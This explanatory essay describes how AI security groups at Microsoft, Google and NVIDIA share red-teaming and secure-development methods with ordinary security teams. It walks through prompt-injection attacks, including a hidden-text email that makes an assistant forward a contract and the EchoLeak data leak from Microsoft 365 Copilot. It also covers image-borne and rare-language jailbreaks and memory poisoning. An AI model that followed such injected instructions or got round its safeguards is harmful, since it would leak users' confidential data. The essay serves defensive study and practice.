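# How a central AI security group spreads its methods through a company's existing security teams

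## What AI security groups do and what security teams already do

AI security means protecting AI systems, and whatever those systems can reach, from people who try to misuse, manipulate or steal them. Large software companies employed security staff long before they sold AI products. These staff review code, stage mock attacks, control access to accounts, watch for intruders, and deal with flaws and break-ins. Companies such as Microsoft and Google have since added a central AI security group of specialists who test AI systems and set security methods for the whole company. Microsoft set up its group in 2018, and the work grew sharply once the company began building language models into its products. A central group cannot examine everything its company ships, so much of its value depends on whether other people can use its methods.

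### The existing security teams

GitLab, which sells a software development platform, publishes much of the handbook its security staff work from, so outsiders can see who does what. GitLab is far smaller than Microsoft or Google, and its deadlines are specific to it, but large companies need the same jobs done, though they may call them by different names.

Application security engineers look for flaws in the company's own software, preferably before customers receive it. In an interview published by GitLab (2020), one engineer described reading code before release, checking plans for new features, writing automated tests and sorting the bug reports that outsiders send in for a reward. Under GitLab's *Triage Rotation*, one engineer at a time, usually for a week, handles questions about proposed code changes, warnings from an automatic code scanner and requests to check outside libraries.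 A colleague who asks about a code change should get a response within two business days and a finished review within five days of its start.

Bigger features get a more thorough review. GitLab's *Application Security Review Process* has up to three stages, which are threat modelling (working out from a system's design who could attack it, how, and what would stop them), close reading of the code, and tests on the running software. A new login method or any handling of user-supplied text is enough reason to ask for a review. GitLab does not hold up releases for these reviews. Other companies use a strict pre-release review, which a product must pass before it becomes available.

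The red team attacks its own company. Its members pick a real adversary, copy that adversary's tools and break in quietly to find out whether the defenders notice. Sometimes they instead work openly with the defenders in short joint exercises. According to GitLab's *Red Team*, colleagues who want bugs found in the product should ask a different group. In AI, however, "red teaming" usually involves testing products.

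Identity and access staff decide what each person and program may access. Their main principle, least privilege, is that each account gets only the access its job requires. In a normal week, they handle new starters, leavers and requests for extra access. GitLab's *Access Management Policy* requires that any change be approved first and that access be removed when someone leaves. They also manage service accounts, the accounts that programs use, as GitLab's *Identity and Access Management (IAM) v3* makes clear.

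Monitoring engineers write the rules that turn system logs into alerts, and adjust the rules that misfire. An alert that almost never fires may be broken, so GitLab's engineers imitate malicious behaviour on their own machines and check that the alert still arrives, as Baltman described on the company's blog. GitLab's incident responders receive the alerts through a system they share with the *Detection Engineering Team*.

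Vulnerability handling starts with a report that something could go wrong, while incident response starts with a sign that something already has. For each vulnerability, GitLab's *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT)* judges how serious the flaw is, helps the developers reproduce and repair it, looks for similar flaws elsewhere in the code, checks that nobody can easily get around the repair, and tells customers. GitLab's *Security Incident Response Team* is on call around the clock for incidents and meets every Monday to review the past week's, including any it handled badly.

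### What the central group does

Microsoft's AI Red Team has described its work in fair detail. AI red teaming means attacking or provoking an AI system to find its failures before others do. However, Feffer and Sinha (2024) found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that companies and regulators had not settled what the term covered or how it related to the older practice of red teaming.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft runs a red-teaming operation. The team begins with the harm that could follow and works backwards to the routes an attacker might take. It narrows the search by considering what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that cannot decode base64, a common way of encoding text, does not need tests with instructions hidden in base64. A model that summarises patient records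 deserves more attention than the same model helping someone write fiction. The team then attacks the whole product, often with several techniques in a row, and reports what it finds. Microsoft leaves repairs to the product teams and gives them the resources for the work.

Google organises the work in a similar way. Daniel Fabian, its head of red teams, said the company's AI Red Team stays close to the traditional red teams but adds the AI expertise that complex attacks require (Security Boulevard: *Google Launches Red Team to Secure AI Systems Against Attacks*, 2023). In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (2026), Fabian still described the red team's core mission as preparing organisations for real attackers.

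Besides testing, the Microsoft team uses its guidance page to offer other people training, a threat-modelling guide for machine-learning systems, a bug bar (a table of which flaws count as security vulnerabilities and how severe each kind is) and PyRIT, a free tool for automating attacks on AI systems.

### One email, seen from both sides

Prompt injection occurs when an AI system follows instructions in text it was supposed to treat only as data. Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The assistant is an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools, and it can search the employee's mail and files and send mail. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction in white text on a white background to find the latest draft contract and forward it to an outside address. The assistant reads the instruction because it has to process the whole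 message to summarise it. It then finds the contract and sends it, and the employee sees only a summary.

A similar attack worked on a real product. In January 2025 researchers at the firm Aim Security reported to Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, leak internal data. They named the attack EchoLeak, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct it in *EchoLeak*. Copilot could not send mail on its own, so the attack put the data in the web address of an image, which the user's program fetched automatically, without a click. Microsoft deployed a fix in May and published an advisory in June that rated the flaw critical, as SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a customer. Willison (2025)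 called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to get the data out.

An ordinary security engineer would recognise much of the EchoLeak attack. Text from a stranger reached a component that acts on text, which is a long-standing concern in application security. The assistant had permission to send files, which it didn't need to write a summary, and an identity engineer would object to that without knowing anything about language models. A confidential document went to an unfamiliar address, and monitoring staff already write alerts for that. Reddy and Gujral matched each step of the attack to entries in the US government's standard catalogue of security controls and found familiar ones throughout, including input validation, least privilege and control over where information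 flows. The attackers needed no AI knowledge for the step in which they used a trusted Microsoft service to fetch an outside address for them, a fault that web testers know as server-side request forgery.

The matching has limits, though. No existing validator checks ordinary prose as strictly as a format check does a date or an account number, so "input validation" only partly describes the defense against a malicious email. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that developers cannot clean free-form language as strictly as structured input.

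### Where the model differs from ordinary software

An engineer can point to the lines of code that cause a software flaw, and changing those lines stops the same attack from working. The classic example is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Developers fix it by sending their own command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

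A language model has no equivalent. It receives the company's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's email as one run of text, and from that text it computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that because the model doesn't inherently distinguish data from instructions, developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He bases this on how models work and gives no measured success rates. His argument explains why an engineer who searches the email assistant's code won't find a line that caused it to follow the stranger's instructions.

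The other difference is that a model's output usually involves a random choice among likely tokens, so the same email can succeed one day and fail the next even if nothing has changed. In a 2023 post for security professionals, Microsoft gave this as a reason to attack an AI system several times in the same operation, whereas a conventional tester could generally expect the same input to give the same result.

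Suppose the hidden instruction works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries it once will probably see nothing, but one who tries it twenty times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Now suppose the developers retrain the model to be more suspicious of instructions inside emails, and the rate falls to 0.5%. Twenty new attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, so the tester may well report the problem as solved. Yet an attacker who sends the message to ten thousand assistants can still expect about fifty successes. The retraining was worth doing, but calling the problem "fixed" is misleading because the attack still sometimes works.

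The contrast between AI security testing and traditional security testing can be overstated. Bullwinkel and colleagues report an operation in which testers used prompt injections to discover a product's internal functions, got the system to generate a script that called them, and ran it to extract private user data. This contradicts SC Media's claim that AI systems lack traditional points of exploitation and that success against them does not mean gaining system privileges. A finding can also be useful when an attack works only some of the time, since a tester can record how many of a hundred attempts succeed.

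EchoLeak contained both kinds of problem. Copilot's filter removed links written in one format but missed another, which is a flaw in code that a developer can repair completely. The second problem was the model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email, and the practical remedy for that is to limit the damage. David C recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and another developer. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the assistant could summarise the stranger's email but could not open the contract or send anything while doing so. Ordinary engineers can build this limit in ordinary code, and it holds however the model behaves, but it makes the assistant less useful.

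### Security, safety and why one group often does both

AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems whether or not an attacker is involved. If the email assistant misreads an innocent request and sends the contract to the wrong client, the company has lost the same document even though no one attacked it. Microsoft's red team uses "safety" more narrowly, mainly for illegal and harmful content such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm.

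Companies often give both jobs to one group because the work overlaps. The same trick for making a model ignore its rules may leak a file in one product and produce abusive text in another, and finding it takes much the same skill. In its 2023 post, Microsoft adds that its testers imitate ordinary users as well as attackers, since both can set off a failure. But combining the jobs widens the gap between the specialists and other security staff. An application security engineer who takes over the group's tests for data theft has no particular preparation for judging whether an answer stereotypes someone. Even Microsoft's red team works with a separate Office of Responsible AI to define such harms.

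### What it means to spread a method

A method has spread when other people can carry out the test, review or response without the specialists. For the email assistant, an application security engineer would ask at the design stage whose text the model will process and which tools it can use while processing it. A tester would run the hidden-instruction attack a hundred times and report how often it succeeds. Monitoring staff would log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, as David C advises, and treat a run of failed calls as a possible sign that an attacker is still refining a message. An incident responder would preserve those logs and would not close the case just because the attack cannot be reproduced.

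Publishing guidance is a weaker achievement. By 2023, Microsoft had released separate materials for incident responders, developers and machine-learning engineers, but a list of documents doesn't show whether or how anyone used them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues count just over 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024, or about twenty a year, and say that the volume of products had already made fully manual testing impractical. AI products also change quickly after a test. A developer can rewrite a model's standing instructions in an afternoon, and last month's findings may no longer apply.

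There are four main views on who should do AI security work. One is that existing security teams should do it by adding AI to the secure development lifecycle (SDL), the security steps a company requires at each stage of building software. A second is that a strong central group should keep the hardest tests and the decisions that depend on them, because the skills are scarce and the attacks change fast. A third is that product teams should have champions, members who train to handle security or responsible-AI questions, usually alongside another job. The fourth is that developers should get the tests and controls automatically through shared tools, such as continuous integration (CI), which builds and tests software each time its code changes. Companies mix the four. Microsoft's central group, for example, tests products itself and also gives away tools and training.

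## The case for giving the work to existing security teams

People who hold this view argue that the model is only one component of an AI product, and that security teams already protect the others, which include a login system, a database, outside libraries and connections to other services. Those teams have also adapted to new technology before, learning to test web applications and later cloud services and internet-connected devices. They already have a budget, a place in the release schedule and the right to see a product team's designs, all of which a new group may need years to obtain. If this view is right, AI specialists should teach security staff what is new about models and then let them do most of the work.

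### The argument from red teaming

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of the older practice they call cyber red teaming. They reason that an intruder will take the easiest way into a chatbot or agent, which consists of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. A red team is meant to imitate a real adversary, so it has to attack the complete product rather than only the model or only the software around it.

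Cyber red teams have procedures and tools that AI red teams lack or have only in weaker form. Before an exercise, a cyber red team and the organisation it will attack agree on rules of engagement, which fix what the team may touch and who receives the results. Cyber red teams also have structured ways to model threats, well-maintained tools, and coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw privately warns the companies it affects before publishing. Sinha and colleagues mention a method for extracting a model's training data that researchers disclosed to OpenAI. OpenAI patched the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too, which better coordination might have prevented. Sinha and colleagues think extending the existing procedures to AI would be quicker and cheaper than building a second set.

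Finally, cyber red teams have to learn about AI anyway because the products they attack now contain it, and AI red teams already have that knowledge. Sinha and colleagues would accept either a cyber team that gains AI experts or an AI team that gains security experts. Their argument therefore supports combining the two kinds of work more strongly than it supports putting the security department in charge.

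The main evidence offered for giving the work to existing security teams is a review of published research. None of its 69 papers on cyber red teaming described an attack on an AI component. All of its 99 papers on AI red teaming did, but none covered the planning stage, scanning for weaknesses or breaking into the ordinary software. However, the review covers only published work, and company red teams publish little of what they do. Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks whole products, so at least one AI group tests both AI components and ordinary software.

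Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that cyber red teams would have to learn attacks specific to AI models, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data to change what the model learns. They would also have to consider harm to people outside the company. A conventional red team worries mostly about damage to the organisation it is testing, but an AI product might worsen a user's mental health or help someone build a weapon. For such cases, Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to consult psychologists, chemists or virologists, and to protect their own testers from disturbing material.

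Tests would also need random variation and a deliberate search for rare failures, because models fail in ways that nobody predicted and engineers often can't work out why. Reports would have to allow for weaknesses that have no known fix. Security people have some practice with these from Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that engineers cannot eliminate in general. They manage it by blocking known exploits and adding further layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording an unfixable weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability. For the email assistant, the class would be "follows instructions in incoming mail", and the route by which the contract leaves the company would be a vulnerability that someone could fix.

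Some researchers reject the merger because they think AI systems are fundamentally different from other software. They want separate disclosure centres and separate reward schemes for people who report AI flaws, and they fear that security procedures will impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the distinction, that safe components can combine into an unsafe system, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they add the right controls. These points are a good argument against testing models in isolation but a weak response to the worry about structure, because two groups could test a whole product together while each kept its own procedures. Sinha and colleagues also say that the vulnerabilities are not fundamentally different, which is hard to reconcile with their own account of new failure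 modes. A more defensible claim is that the attacker's route and the resulting damage are often familiar even when the flaw is new.

### Which team would do what before release

Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, a guide for other organisations, sets out the work in steps. A company first decides what the AI system is for. It then assembles a team from across the organisation, including security, privacy, legal and data science staff and the people responsible for the business problem, and gives them all a primer on how models work. The team reviews which existing controls suit the planned use and fills any gaps. For example, a company that already encrypts stored data may need to extend that encryption to the model to prevent theft or tampering.

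Google also advises companies to "retain and retrain" their security, privacy and compliance staff. It argues that these people can learn AI skills faster than a company can hire AI experts, who would still need time to learn how the company works. This is plausible, but Google gives no figures to support it. Google's own practice is mixed, since it has a specialist AI Red Team alongside its traditional red teams.

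SC Media goes further and names owners. It divides AI security into four areas:

- Policy and vendor-risk staff decide which AI tools the company may use.
- Identity staff control what AI agents can access.
- Application security engineers handle flaws in products that contain models.
- Fraud and monitoring staff deal with deepfakes and AI-written scams.

A council with members from each area coordinates the work but does none of it. SC Media, a trade publication, warns against giving everything to one team because, for example, policy staff lack the expertise to deal with flaws in an application. It proposed this scheme itself and cites no company that tried it and measured the result. The first and last areas have little to do with attacks on the products a company ships. The other two are more useful here, and most of the pre-release work in them would go to people who already do something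 similar.

Design review is probably the security skill that transfers most easily to AI systems. *SAIF in the real world*, by Chuvakin and Stone of Google Cloud, compares three imaginary assistants. One answers new employees' questions from internal documents, another is a public chatbot, and the third handles customer service and can cancel orders and make purchases. All three are open to prompt injection, but the risk rises from the first to the third because more people can reach the assistant or it can do more damage. Application security engineers already make this kind of judgement about ordinary software.

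Existing security teams could still misjudge who can attack an AI system. Only a customer's own employees could type questions into Microsoft 365 Copilot, so a reviewer might have rated it as an internal tool, but the EchoLeak attack arrived in an email from an outsider. The reviewer has to ask who can write anything the model will read, which is a wider group than the people who can use it. An AI specialist could teach that in an afternoon, but an engineer who has never heard it will leave a large gap in the threat model.

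Security testers can apply some of their existing skills to AI systems. The connection between a model and the rest of a product needs authentication, input checks and limits on how often someone can call it, and ordinary testers know how to attack all of those. Chuvakin and Stone also include attacks on the model itself and tests of the controls that screen its inputs and outputs. For that work, testers need to learn new techniques and get into the habit of repeating each attack.

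Identity staff would treat an agent much like a service account with powerful permissions. According to SC Media, they would add limits on what the agent may do on someone else's behalf, enforcement of those limits while it runs, and a way to withdraw its access. Chuvakin and Stone describe a similar extension for the people who build the model, who need new roles that separate, for example, those who may train it from those who may only use it. The weakness is that an access system can identify which account is acting but not whose words prompted the action. When the email assistant forwards the contract, its account may have every permission it needs.

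Monitoring has to start before release, because nobody can search logs that the product never recorded. Chuvakin and Stone want a record of who used the model, what changed and which significant decisions it made, with alerts for sudden spikes in activity or unexpected outputs. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, had already suggested checking such records by running the attacks that would hurt the company most, confirming that each leaves a trace, and sending those traces to the system where analysts already look for intruders. GitLab's engineers already check ordinary alerts this way. Analysts would still have to learn what a suspicious prompt looks like. In interviews at 28 organisations, Siva Kumar and colleagues found that most security staff had little idea how to detect an attack on a model.

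### How Microsoft spread security work in 2002

Supporters of this view often cite Microsoft's SDL, which began as an emergency response. In July 2001 a self-spreading program called Code Red got into Microsoft's web server through an error in a single line of code. Siva Kumar and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, write that in January 2002 the company stopped developing new software for two months, paired security experts with developers and fixed the security bugs it knew about. The SDL grew out of that collaboration.

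The halt was probably narrower than this makes it sound. *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002) reported that the Windows division had suspended work on its next server product for one month, though Neowin's *Microsoft briefly stopped Windows development in February 2002 to focus on security* gives the eventual length as two months. It was still a large effort. Steve Lipner, who helped lead it, told CODE Magazine that about four people trained 8,500 Windows staff in the last week of January, filling a room of roughly 950 seats ten times. On 1 February everyone stopped their other work and began with threat models. Microsoft had already tried the approach on a product with a few hundred developers, but Glenn Pittaway, another Microsoft manager, recalled in SecurityWeek that using it on the 9,000-person Windows team at first seemed "ridiculous".

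*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the permanent process that followed. The central security team gave each product team an adviser, called a "security buddy", who stayed with it from planning to release. Developers and testers did most of the work. They built the threat models, ran code scanners, reviewed one another's code and fed the software malformed input to see whether it broke. The central team taught the courses, answered hard questions and did a final review before release. Lipner and Howard say that most engineers, including experienced ones, joined Microsoft without the necessary security skills, so the company required training every year.

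This is encouraging for anyone who wants to hand AI security to people who don't yet understand it, because Microsoft had thousands of engineers with little security training do security work as part of their normal jobs. But those engineers were developers, and a central group that already existed two years before the halt taught them (Howard, 2000, *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative*). Lipner and Howard call such a group critical to success. The SDL is thus good evidence that a company can spread a method widely, but weaker evidence that security staff are the right people to receive this one. The SDL also depended on more than a company can create by announcement, since Lipner (2019), in *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software*, credits its success largely to a team that helped developers instead of measuring their compliance, and to developers who accepted that security mattered.

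### Did the SDL reduce vulnerabilities?

Siva Kumar and colleagues report that after Microsoft introduced the SDL, the number of reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and by 91% from the 2000 version of its SQL Server database to the 2005 version. People often repeat these figures.

The 45% matches a count by Jeff Jones, a security strategy director at Microsoft, who compared each version of Windows in its first year on sale. According to IT Business, Microsoft fixed 65 flaws in XP and left 54 unpatched, a total of 119. In Vista it fixed 36 and left 30 unpatched, a total of 66, or 45% fewer. Computerworld's *Microsoft Vista most secure Windows* gives XP's total as 129, which would make the drop 49%.

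Computerworld's *Microsoft ballyhoos Vista's lower patch count* reported readers' complaints that XP dated from 2001 and that the fair comparison was with Service Pack 2, the updated XP that people were using. When Jones ran the numbers again for 2007, Vista had only 20% fewer vulnerabilities than Service Pack 2, or 28% fewer counting just the two most serious grades, according to Softpedia's *Microsoft Still Shooting at XP SP2 with the Vista Gun*. Michael Howard, writing for Microsoft in 2008, claimed a reduction of about 50% against Service Pack 2, though he and Jones may have counted different periods.

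The 91% is harder to check because Siva Kumar and colleagues give the percentage without the counts. The figure may come from a post by Jones that a colleague recommended on a Microsoft blog in March 2008, in reply to people who called the Vista result a fluke. The counts matter because a fall from 11 flaws to 1 and a fall from 110 to 10 are both 91%, but luck could explain much of the first.

Even with perfect counts, comparing an old version with a new one can't show what the SDL achieved, because the number of reported vulnerabilities depends on how hard people look for them. A sceptic quoted in SC Magazine's *Microsoft Vista safer in first year than other operating systems* knew of no businesses that were running Vista, which gave attackers little reason to target it. Hulme, in *Microsoft's Security Development Life Cycle (SDL) Metrics*, believed that Microsoft's software had improved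 but accepted that public counts can fall for reasons unrelated to how a company develops its products. The comparison could also make Vista look worse than it was, if more people were hunting for flaws in 2007 than in 2002.

The newer products also differed from the older ones in many other ways. Their developers had training, scanning tools, threat models, a final review and the attention of senior management, and some of the products had safer default settings. The totals therefore don't show how much pairing experts with developers contributed, which is the part most relevant to AI. The central team believed that threat modelling mattered most, but Lipner and Howard present this as the team's opinion. A better test would have compared similar products over the same period, some with the SDL and some without.

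The closest thing to such a test is a comparison with a competitor. Microsoft's *Benefits of the Security Development Life Cycle* (2006) quotes David Litchfield, an outside researcher who compared SQL Server with Oracle's database. He said that SQL Server's flaw count had been very low since 2002 and credited the SDL, because Microsoft used the lessons of each mistake to improve its process while Oracle kept making the same basic errors. His opinion carries some weight because he did not work for Microsoft, but the two companies differed in much more than their development process. The improvement also began before SQL Server 2005, so the emergency work on the older version may deserve part of the credit.

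In 2005 Lipner and Howard wrote that it was "premature" to make conclusive claims about the SDL, although they called it effective later in the same paper. The whole programme probably made Microsoft's software safer. The 45% and 91% figures are weak evidence of how much safer, and we can learn nothing from them about flaws in AI models.

### How Microsoft added AI to the SDL

When Microsoft announced an extension called SDL for AI in February 2026, it did not need a new rule to bring AI products into the process. Lipner and Howard explain that by 2005 the SDL was becoming compulsory for software that handled personal information, would be used by organisations or connected to a network, whatever technology it contained. The email assistant meets all three conditions. Microsoft was also used to changing the SDL's requirements. In 2023 alone, it added six, retired six and made major changes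 to another 19.

The extension, as Microsoft describes it, covers six areas:

- threat modelling for AI systems
- observability, meaning the ability to see what an AI system is doing
- protection of AI memory, which can hold sensitive information from earlier use
- identity and access rules for agents, particularly where several work together
- a process for releasing and managing models
- ways to shut an AI system down safely

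Threat modelling, observability and agent identity are close to the work that application security, monitoring and identity staff already do. Memory and shutdown have less obvious owners, and Microsoft does not say in its announcement which team is responsible for any of the six.

According to the announcement, Microsoft wants requirements that teams can adapt to their own products without losing the protection, because AI systems behave more flexibly than ordinary software. Policy staff and engineers are supposed to write the requirements and build threat models together, try the defences on real workloads, and revise the requirements quickly. Engineers should also get examples of good work, an explanation of how each defence reduces risk, and reusable designs.

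A conventional requirement might ban an unsafe function, and a scanner can find every use of it. A requirement for the email assistant might instead be that text from outsiders must never cause a file to leave the company. One team could meet it by removing the assistant's ability to send files, and another by asking the user to confirm before each file is sent. The flexible rule suits more products, but a reviewer has to judge whether each design satisfies it, and a team in a hurry can more easily argue that its design does. Microsoft's announcement doesn't report how many products have adopted the new requirements or whether they have reduced the number of flaws.

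In the same announcement, Microsoft calls threats to AI "fundamentally different" from conventional ones and gives this as a reason for bringing them into a process more than twenty years old. It says an AI system mixes material that conventional software would keep in separate trusted and untrusted areas. A developer who reused an ordinary email program's threat model for an AI version would miss the most important attack.

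Both claims can be true because the SDL is mainly a schedule of questions and duties. At the design stage, a team must work out who could attack the product and how. Before release, it must test the defences, and someone outside the team must review the result. These steps are the same for any type of flaw, but the list of attacks, the tests and the evidence that counts as a pass have to change. Lipner and Howard expected such changes, and gave new kinds of attack as the reason for yearly training.

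Some parts of the original process fit AI badly. In 2005, the final review took place two to six months before the software was finished, and the software had to be nearly stable by then. Microsoft says model updates and new agent behaviour now outpace traditional reviews. Cloud services, which may ship several times a day, raised the same problem before AI products did, and Microsoft had already moved to frequent, partly automatic checks for them. It now recommends keeping human reviews for the most critical products and situations. AI makes the problem worse, but a security team that already reviews cloud services will have some experience of it.

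### Do the methods work on systems that behave randomly?

A more serious doubt is that security procedures may depend on software behaving the same way every time. A tester reports a flaw, a developer reproduces it, and after the repair the same attack fails. When a repair to a model only makes the attack succeed less often, it is unclear when to close the report.

Security teams have more experience with results that depend on chance than this suggests. Fuzz testing, which feeds software large amounts of malformed input, was already part of the SDL in 2005. Lipner and Howard note that its results are not fully predictable, because the tools run for a limited time and may miss bugs. They also say that the final review is more than pass-or-fail and can't find every remaining flaw. It is meant to give managers a picture of how well the product is likely to withstand attack, and a success rate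 over several hundred attempts would fit into that picture quite easily.

The comparison with fuzzing is limited, because most of the uncertainty in fuzzing is in the search. Once the tool has found a crash, developers can usually reproduce it from the same input and repair the code. With a model, uncertainty remains even after developers have found a flaw and tried to repair it. Security teams have dealt with unpredictable searches and, in cases such as Spectre, with flaws that nobody can fully fix, but they have rarely faced both in the same product. They would need to agree beforehand how many attempts a test requires and what failure rate the company will accept. For the email assistant, that rate might be zero for sending files and higher for clumsy summaries. Testing cannot establish a zero rate, so the company would have to remove the assistant's permission to send files.

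Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want AI red teams to learn more from cybersecurity, including its shared catalogue of attackers' methods, its continuous monitoring and its incident response. They think much of what people call AI red teaming could become structured, automated testing. But they complain that cybersecurity has reduced red teaming to a contest to break things. They think a red team should start before anyone writes code, by asking whether the problem needs AI and whom the product might harm even if it works as intended. They would bring in policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field where the product will be used. A security team could organise those discussions, but its experience with stolen files and broken access controls gives it no special authority to settle them.

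## The case for a strong central group

An application security engineer who takes on AI testing still has code to review and bug reports to sort. Supporters of a strong central group think the hardest AI tests need people who do little else. They would let other staff run routine checks, but they want specialists to attack the most dangerous products and influence whether the company releases them.

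### Why specialists might keep the hardest tests

The usual argument is that the skills are scarce. Ray's 2024 feature on Microsoft's news site, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, calls expert red teamers "a limited resource". NVIDIA wrote that many security teams had to assess AI products without the skills to do it. NVIDIA may be inclined to see a need for training, since its AI red team taught a course at the Black Hat security conference, but Siva Kumar and colleagues had found much the same in their interviews with security staff.

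It is less clear which skills are scarce. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks written by hand often work as well as attacks that require complex calculations on the model's internals. In *How Google Does It*, Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) likewise argue that many attacks, including prompt injection, don't require an advanced degree, and that most red teams already have what matters most, an attacker's mindset.

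Judging the results can be harder. A language model can check answers for hate speech fairly well, but Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they have had to call in experts. Few product teams would have enough work for a linguist, but Microsoft's team has recruited one, along with a neuroscientist and a national security specialist, and its members speak 17 languages between them.

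Another argument is that attacks change too quickly for part-time testers to follow. Prompt injection became much more dangerous once assistants could read business documents and act on them. In 2024 Microsoft's team had to test several new kinds of product, including text-to-video models. By 2025 it was studying memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets an assistant to remember something false. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) recommends trying each new technique on products that have already passed earlier tests. This is easier for a group that ran those tests and kept the records.

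A central group can also use what it learns from one product to test another. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes how the company's red team, while testing the Phi-3.5 family of small language models, got around safeguards by writing in languages and scripts that are rare in training data. The team later used the same methods on other systems, especially models that handle spoken input and output. A tester who worked only on Phi might never have told the people building those models. However, warnings can spread without central testers. When Microsoft confirms a flaw in one AI service, it opens cases for other services that use similar models. This requires a central place to send findings, but the people who find the flaws can work anywhere.

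Finally, supporters say an independent group can object to a release. A tester whose manager wants to ship on Friday may find it hard to recommend a delay. Microsoft's AI Red Team operates independently of the product teams, though this doesn't give it the power to stop a release. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, its task is only to identify risks. Product teams take their plans to a separate pre-release review, where responsible-AI experts can add requirements.

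Google also separates testing from the decision. Its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) says senior reviewers consider the test results before they decide on a launch, and its *Progress Report* (2026) names a forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory, that approves new models. At both companies, the red team supplies evidence and someone else can refuse approval, though the number of reviews a company holds doesn't show how often that happens.

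### How Microsoft's team began and how it works

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the team in 2018 from cybersecurity specialists. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that it grew out of the company's existing red-team work. At first it looked mainly for ordinary vulnerabilities and for evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi led researchers who studied whether generative AI could harm people, including through faults its developers had overlooked. Ray reports that the groups joined forces because they decided they would be stronger together.

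The team's work changed gradually. In 2021 the team still concentrated on application security, and in later years it spent more of its time testing for harmful content. This history also somewhat supports the previous view, because the specialists began as security staff and learned about AI on the job.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* is the group's own account of its methods, and its members chose which cases to publish. For each operation, the team describes the system it tested, the person it imitated, the techniques it used, the weakness they exploited and the resulting harm. Where possible, it matches the techniques to two public catalogues of attacks, one for ordinary systems and one for AI, so a security engineer who has never tested a model can recognise part of the report.

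In one operation, testers examined an AI product that processed video. They scanned the services behind it and found an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. They uploaded a malicious playlist file and checked the replies for details of the company's internal systems. This was server-side request forgery, a well-known fault in ordinary web software. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

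Another operation did target a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused when testers typed a request for help with something illegal, but often complied when they wrote the instructions on an image. In a third operation, the testers imitated an ordinary user of an image generator. They asked for scenes with, for example, a secretary and a boss, without specifying the gender of either. They generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled the people by hand, because a single image could not reveal a tendency.

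The red team sends a finding to Microsoft's Responsible AI Measurement Team, which works out how serious the problem is, and other groups then deal with it. For example, in tests of a Phi-4 model that accepts speech, the model guessed something sensitive about the speaker in 27% of prompts, most often their personality or where they came from. When the developers added a standing instruction not to do this, the rate fell to 0.4%. This fix takes little work, but developers who download a Phi model can leave the instruction out.

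Serious problems may need several rounds of attack and repair. Microsoft reports that this process reduced harmful output from its Phi-3 models by 75% on average. It used the test results to choose further training material, so the models may have improved more on these tests than they would against a new attack.

### How Google and NVIDIA organise the work

Google has kept its AI Red Team closer to a traditional red team. *AI red teaming tradecraft*, by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues, lists Daniel Fabian as the leader of Google's security, privacy and machine-learning red teams, so the AI testers and their security colleagues shared a manager. DeepMind had a separate team for attack and defence. Google also separates security testing from testing for harmful content, whereas Microsoft combined the two.

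In a Google exercise, the team first decides who an imaginary attacker is, what they can do and what they want, and then plans a way to get it. If the plan requires access to an internal system, the traditional red team may break in first to give the AI specialists that access. Fabian and Rosenblatt explain that the testers may attack only systems that Google's parent company owns and manages, may not bribe or threaten anyone, and must never touch real customer data, so they create artificial accounts to attack.

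The testers log everything they do and afterwards compare the log with what the defenders noticed. They write up the attack as a narrative for the teams concerned, who can use it to improve products, alerts and spending plans. The exercise gives monitoring staff and incident responders practice as well as a list of flaws. Fabian and Crisp admit that the findings can be hard to act on and that some attacks have no simple fix.

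NVIDIA's team works "under the banner of information security" and includes both professional attackers and data scientists. NVIDIA divides an assessment into four parts:

- reconnaissance, or finding out what is there to attack
- ordinary technical vulnerabilities
- weaknesses in the model
- harm and abuse

The company says an existing red team could probably do the first two tasks, machine-learning researchers the third and a responsible-AI team the last. But it prefers to keep the people who do this work on the same team or on neighbouring ones. As evidence that they learn from one another, it says its security testers now contribute to academic papers and its data scientists get credit for finding software vulnerabilities.

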